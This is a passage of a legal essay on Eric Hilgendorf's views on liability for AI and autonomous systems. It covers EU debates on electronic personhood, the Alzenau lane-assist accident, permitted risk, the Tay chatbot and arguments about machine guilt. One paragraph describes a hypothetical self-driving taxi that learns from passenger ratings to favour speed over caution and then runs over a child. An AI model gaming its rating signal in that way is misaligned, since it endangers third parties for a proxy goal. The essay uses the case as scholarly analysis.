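On 25 April 2018, the Commission published the communication that had worried Nevejans, and no proposal for electronic persons followed. In June it set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to advise on its strategy, and Hilgendorf became a member that month. The University of Würzburg announced his membership in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), and Daily Nous' *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* also lists him among the 52 experts.

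A year later the group issued its *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). One recommendation was to "refrain from establishing legal personality for AI systems or robots", according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by an organisation whose founders had worked on the document. The Catholic bishops' conferences of the EU had asked for the same thing in 2017, and they welcomed the group's "clear statement" in COMECE's *Will the EU face AI’s ethical, legal and political challenges?*

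The recommendation may not reflect Hilgendorf's own view. He was one of 52 members and may have supported it, opposed it or let it pass. Its call to "refrain" from legal personality is also stricter than his 2018 ranking, in which the e-person was an acceptable second choice.

The Expert Group on Liability, a separate body, came closer to that ranking. Its members saw "currently no need" for legal personality. They thought that harm from autonomous technology can generally be traced to risks that existing persons can answer for, and that where it can't, new laws directed at individuals are better than a new kind of person. They recommended strict liability for the operator, meaning whoever controls the risk and benefits from it, but they mainly had in mind machines that move in public spaces, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. The report therefore supports Hilgendorf's preference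 for strict liability, but its recommendation would not cover Tay, the case he used to explain that preference.

The experts also suggested filling gaps of this kind by extending vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer liable for its staff's mistakes. A hospital that would have to pay for a surgeon's mistake would also have to pay for an equivalent mistake by a surgical robot. Hilgendorf does not consider this idea in the lecture or the Bundestag answer. It might help less in Germany than elsewhere, because in cases not based on a contract, a German employer can often avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

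*The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a critical assessment, objects to the group's "radical exclusion" of electronic personhood. "Radical" seems too strong, since the experts qualified their conclusion with "currently" and expressly left open how company law might develop.

The European Parliament abandoned the idea on 20 October 2020, declaring in *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) that it was "not necessary to give legal personality to AI-systems". Members reasoned that harm from such systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. They admitted that it may be impossible to trace a particular harm to a human decision, but wrote that the law can still hold liable those who create, maintain or control the risk. They compared the operator of an AI system to the owner of a car and asked for strict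 liability for high-risk systems. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to Parliament's summary.

In an annex, members also wanted future legislation to start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience". Papakonstantinou and de Hert replied that companies have no conscience either. They are right that conscience is irrelevant to legal personality, but this does not affect Parliament's main argument that the law can hold the people responsible liable without making AI systems legal persons.

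EU institutions have shown little sign of returning to the idea since. Under their revised product liability rules, software itself is not liable. The question has come up again in Britain. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, contains a section headed "Separate legal personality for AI?"

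## The Aschaffenburg car accident: what criminal law can and cannot do

Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer, often presents a case that is more about blame than money. In a July 2018 interview, he described a 60-year-old man who had a stroke while driving near Aschaffenburg, in Bavaria. The man wrenched the steering wheel, and the car would normally have come to rest in the embankment. But its lane-keeping assistant, which steers a drifting car back into its lane, returned it to the road. The car continued at high speed into the next town, where it killed a young woman and her child. The driver survived with serious injuries.

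Goethe-Institut's *Self-driving Cars A Question of Individual Cases?* dates the accident to 2012 and places it in Alzenau, near Aschaffenburg. It says the driver had the stroke at the entrance to the town, lost consciousness and kept gripping the wheel, which jerked the car to the right. This differs slightly from the interview, in which the car reached the town only after the stroke. *Strafrechtliche Produktverantwortung für Softwarefehler bei autonomen Systemen* (2019), a briefing from Universität Würzburg's law faculty, confirms the year and the deaths of a mother and her son. Neither source is independent of Hilgendorf, since the first introduces the accident as a case he presents and the second comes from his own faculty.

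Hilgendorf finds the civil side simple because liability insurance pays. The car's keeper is strictly liable, even when an unconscious driver has done nothing careless.

Hilgendorf finds nobody criminally responsible. The car cannot bear responsibility, the driver is more victim than perpetrator, and the manufacturer could not have built a better car with the technology of the time. He called the accident "fate, so to speak". This view of the driver assumes that the stroke came without warning. If the driver had felt ill beforehand and set off anyway, prosecutors could have charged him with negligent killing.

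### Why punishment requires fault

In his Munich lecture, Hilgendorf said that strict liability is out of the question in criminal law. When a car injures someone, the loss already exists, and civil law only settles who bears it. But punishment inflicts a further harm and adds a public reproach, which is unjust to a person who did nothing wrong. German courts treat "no punishment without guilt" as a constitutional principle.

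German lawyers take the requirement of fault seriously even for parking fines. Swiss law allows the authorities to fine a car's keeper for minor traffic offences without proof of fault. Gless and Janal (2016), in *Hochautomatisiertes und autonomes Autofahren*, call this rule a foreign body in Swiss law and report that German lawyers consider it unthinkable. If the German authorities cannot find out who parked a car illegally, they can charge the keeper for the cost of the proceedings but cannot impose the fine.

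The Würzburg briefing argues that compensation is not enough when people die, partly because companies and insurers can work the expected damages into their prices. But it accepts that criminal law cannot have an equivalent of strict product liability. Prosecutors have to find a particular manager, developer or programmer who is personally to blame.

In his 2016 answer to the Bundestag, Hilgendorf says that holding machines criminally responsible is obviously incompatible with the basic values of German criminal law, but he does not say which values. Earlier in the document he describes German law as founded on humanism and the Enlightenment, with the human being as its point of reference, so he most likely means guilt. In a 1952 ruling, the Federal Court of Justice explained guilt as blame for choosing to do wrong when one could have chosen to obey the law, and a lane-keeping assistant makes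 no such choice.

The comparison with companies supports the case for the e-person in civil law, but not in criminal law. A German limited company can owe damages, but German courts cannot convict it of a crime. If its managers have committed an offence connected with the business, the authorities can only impose a regulatory fine on the company.

Hilgendorf wrote a chapter in 2012 on whether robots can act culpably, and later authors cite it on related points. Gless cites it in *Von der Verantwortung einer E-Person* (2017) when explaining that an offender should feel punishment as a personal harm, or that the people around him should see it as one. The second alternative could apply to a robot that feels nothing. Hilgendorf's 2016 answer suggests he thinks robots cannot be guilty, and Gless's citation is not evidence that he thinks they can.

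### Permitted risk

Hilgendorf wrote in 2016 that the people who make and program machines can be criminally responsible if they intentionally or negligently cause damage, whether by act or omission. He also warned against exposing them to excessive liability, since every technical product can fail and cause damage. His examples included seat belts, airbags, parking assistants, traffic-jam systems and automatic collision avoidance. To limit the risk of liability, he recommended the doctrine of permitted risk, under which creating a socially accepted risk is not negligent.

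Airbags show why manufacturers need the doctrine of permitted risk. A designer knows that, among millions of airbags, a few will go off at the wrong moment and injure somebody. Gless and Janal explain that in criminal law, lawyers more or less infer a breach of the duty of care when the harm was foreseeable. By that reasoning, the designer would be negligent whenever an airbag hurt someone. Under the doctrine, selling airbags is not careless even though some injuries are foreseeable, because airbags save far more people than they injure and society tolerates the remaining danger.

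The doctrine covers only the danger that remains after careful work. According to the Universität Würzburg briefing, the standard is what a careful manufacturer would have decided after weighing the risks to users against the cost of more safety, and manufacturers must do more where lives are at stake. Suppose a parking assistant fails to detect a small child behind the car, and the car injures the child. If the manufacturer tested the sensors properly and told drivers to keep looking, its engineers have probably committed no crime. If they skipped the tests, they may be guilty of negligent bodily harm. If managers learn that the sensors miss children and keep selling the system, they could conceivably be guilty of an intentional offence. If the car merely dents another car, nobody has committed a crime, because negligent damage to property is not an offence in Germany.

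The briefing treats the duty to monitor products after sale as a kind of obligation that manufacturers take on in return for the exemption. Manufacturers who learn of a new danger must act to protect customers and third parties, and must correct the fault before they deliver new systems. This duty limits how far Hilgendorf's verdict on Alzenau applies to later accidents. In 2012 a manufacturer could perhaps say that nobody had thought of a lane-keeping assistant guiding an unconscious driver into a town. Manufacturers who knew of the accident could no longer say this, so "fate" would be a much less convincing answer to a second accident of the same kind.

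The briefing's standard also has a weakness because it weighs the risks to users, and the woman and child in Alzenau were not using the assistant. Drivers get most of the benefit from such systems, while pedestrians bear part of the danger without having agreed to it. Hilgendorf wants a public discussion about which risks to permit, and courts would then apply the result. That would at least give pedestrians a say, but a prosecutor has to decide about a particular accident even if the discussion is unresolved.

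Machines that learn make the decision harder. Gless and Janal write that manufacturers have almost a carte blanche if they can plead that they did not foresee what a car would learn. But if they have to anticipate everything, every accident is foreseeable, and strict standards could stop them from building such cars at all.

### Tay in criminal law

In the hypothetical version of the Tay case, P ends up in hospital after the chatbot insults her. Hilgendorf names insult and bodily harm as the possible offences. Insult requires intent, and nobody at Microsoft wanted Tay to insult P. Bodily harm can also be committed negligently, but only if somebody could have foreseen and avoided the injury. Hilgendorf concludes "Responsibility gap!" without spelling out the steps that lead to it.

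The gap may be smaller than he suggests, since it exists only where neither the people who misused the robot nor its developers can be held criminally liable. Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024) point out in *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* that someone who deliberately uses a robot to commit a crime is as liable as if they had used any other tool. Pranksters who trained Tay to abuse strangers could therefore be convicted of insult if the police found them. A Microsoft developer who should have expected the attack could be guilty of negligent bodily harm, though a prosecutor would also have to show that an injury like P's was foreseeable.

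Permitted risk also helps to create the gap, because the more risks the law allows manufacturers to take, the more often a machine will injure someone without anybody being guilty. Hilgendorf recommended the doctrine in 2016 and complained about the gap in 2018. The two positions are compatible, but together they suggest that the gap is less a surprise caused by technology than a foreseeable result of protecting useful products.

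He lists four possible responses:

- **An electronic person.** This is surprising after his 2016 answer, in which he ruled out criminal responsibility for machines. In the summary at the end of the lecture he mentions the e-person only under civil law, so he probably listed it here for completeness.
- **Accepting the gap.** He did this himself when he called the Alzenau accident fate. It also fits his remark to the Bundestag that criminal law should be the last resort. He admitted in the July interview, though, that people are irritated when no criminal law applies and they feel that one should.
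- **Stretching existing offences, or the concept of negligence.** A looser concept of negligence would be hard to confine to robots. Surgeons, drivers and builders would face it too.
- **A new offence.** Legislators could make it a crime to put dangerous autonomous systems on the market without adequate safeguards.

Only the new offence returns in his summary, as something "possible" in the long run.

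### How the new offence would work

Hilgendorf suggests that the harm might be an "objective condition of punishability", something that must happen before a court can punish the offender, but that the offender need not have intended or been able to foresee. German law already has such a condition for brawls. Someone who joins a brawl can be punished for taking part if it leads to a death or serious injury, even if they did not strike the blow and had no reason to expect that result.

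In the Tay case, a prosecutor would then have to prove that a manager at Microsoft released a dangerous chatbot without adequate safeguards, and did so intentionally or, if the legislature included negligence, carelessly. The prosecutor would also have to prove that Tay harmed P, but not that the manager could have foreseen that an insult would put somebody in hospital. Foreseeability is one of the hardest things to prove when a machine has learned its behaviour after release.

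The manager's punishment would then depend partly on luck. If two managers released equally unsafe chatbots, only the one whose chatbot hurt somebody would go to court. Hilgendorf could reply that both did wrong and that the condition only spares the luckier one. That reply works if releasing an unsafe system is bad enough to deserve punishment even when nobody is hurt. If it isn't, the manager is being punished for the harm, and the offence comes close to the strict liability that Hilgendorf excludes from criminal law.

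The offence would also leave much of the gap open. If Microsoft's safeguards were adequate by the standards of March 2016, nobody could be punished, however badly P was hurt. The offence would have changed nothing in Alzenau either, because in Hilgendorf's view the manufacturer could not have built a better car.

Gless and Whalen-Bridge argue against this approach. They think it may be reasonable, when unpredictable robots first appear, to treat merely exposing people to them as negligent. In the long term, they prefer strict licensing and civil compensation, and would abandon the idea of punishing people just for developing and marketing robots that learn. Hilgendorf's offence is narrower, because it requires inadequate safeguards. But licensing lets an authority demand the safeguards before anyone gets hurt, an advantage he does not discuss on the slides. In their volume, Thomas Weigend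 considers a response missing from Hilgendorf's list, which is to punish the company, provided that people acting for it were at least negligent in designing, programming or controlling the robot.

In 2012 Hilgendorf said "We don't need new laws and no new criminal law", according to The Local. He was dismissing discussions such as the philosopher Andreas Matthias's proposal of a criminal law for robots, which rested on the theory that robots would one day answer for themselves, like a teenager who leaves home. The offence Hilgendorf considered in 2018 is aimed at humans, so he had not adopted Matthias's view, but he had become more willing to change the criminal law. A plausible reason is the chatbot Tay, which went online in between.

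### Could a machine be guilty?

Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots cause harm, Who is to blame?*, reject punishment for robots "as things stand today", because robots cannot see themselves as morally responsible or understand retribution. Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, ask how long this view can last. They argue that society attributes guilt to people according to its own needs and practices. Every human act may have causes that predate the person's decision, but we treat the act as the person's own because we cannot trace exactly how it came about. A learning robot's behaviour may be just as hard to trace. If people came to see robots as fit to bear responsibility, the law could follow, and Simmler and Markwalder think a guilty robot may be neither unrealistic nor unlikely in the future. One of their examples, a social bot that commits defamation online,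 resembles Tay.

Their argument is better at explaining how the law might change than at showing that it should. Not knowing why a machine did something is a poor reason to blame it, since engineers often can't explain why a bridge collapsed either. But the argument does weaken any claim that machine guilt will always be impossible. Hilgendorf may not be making that claim, since he wrote in the same 2016 document that our image of the human being is a product of cultural history and will keep changing. The values behind his objection could change with it.

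In her 2017 essay, Gless requires more than social acceptance; there must also be a general ability to examine one's own conduct morally, an idea she traces from Locke and Kant to Hannah Arendt. She also describes this ability as having desires about one's own desires, as when a person craves chocolate but wishes not to crave it. Her example of a machine without it is a self-driving taxi that learns from hurried passengers' bad ratings to favor speed over caution, and then runs over a child. The taxi has measured how well it performs its task, but it cannot evaluate whether it should want good ratings if getting them endangers people. Gless thought it easy to imagine androids that could question their choices in this way, so her condition excludes the robots of 2017 but not necessarily later ones.

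Gless also asks how an e-person would be punished. Some writers propose permanent shutdown as a death penalty, or unpaid work for the community. Gless finds corrective measures more natural, such as sending a car that has learned bad habits to driving school. She closes with a half-serious draft by her colleague Kurt Seelmann, under which an e-person would face a lifelong electronic pillory or, in milder cases, up to a week without power. Cutting the power protects the public whether or not the machine understands why, so it is hard to see what calling it punishment would add.

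### The German debate in 2025 and 2026

In *Lasse Ferdinand Quarck*, a review of a Kiel dissertation, Spilgies (2026) reports that most German-language authors who have recently written books on the subject reject criminal responsibility for AI, both under present law and as a reform. He includes Simmler, who co-wrote *Guilty Robots?*, on the basis of a 2025 book. Simmler need not have changed position, since the earlier article was about what might become possible. But Simmler's example shows that someone can regard guilt as a social attribution and still not want to punish machines.

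Lasse Quarck belongs to the minority, as does Möllenbeck, who argued for a "machine criminal law" in 2025. Quarck starts from the principle of permitted risk, under which manufacturers, programmers and users are not negligent if they have all taken proper care. He thinks the resulting gap in liability is intolerable because people would lose confidence in rules that a machine can break without consequences. He would therefore punish the AI itself as an e-person, but only "strong" AI with human-like abilities, which he expects to take decades.

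Spilgies objects that this assumes what Quarck has to prove, because an unpunished act damages confidence in the law only if people already see the one who acted as capable of defying it. He adds that Quarck's reasoning could equally justify punishing children. His review is hostile, but this objection is a good one. German law does not punish a five-year-old who starts a fire, and few people conclude that arson is allowed. Spilgies also complains that Quarck ignores published doubts about whether the gap exists at all, including one in a 2013 volume that Hilgendorf co-edited.

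Quarck's e-person also differs from Hilgendorf's. Quarck wants a defendant whom a court can find guilty, so he has to show that a machine can act and bear guilt. Hilgendorf's e-person would need neither ability, because it would be a debtor with money assigned to it.
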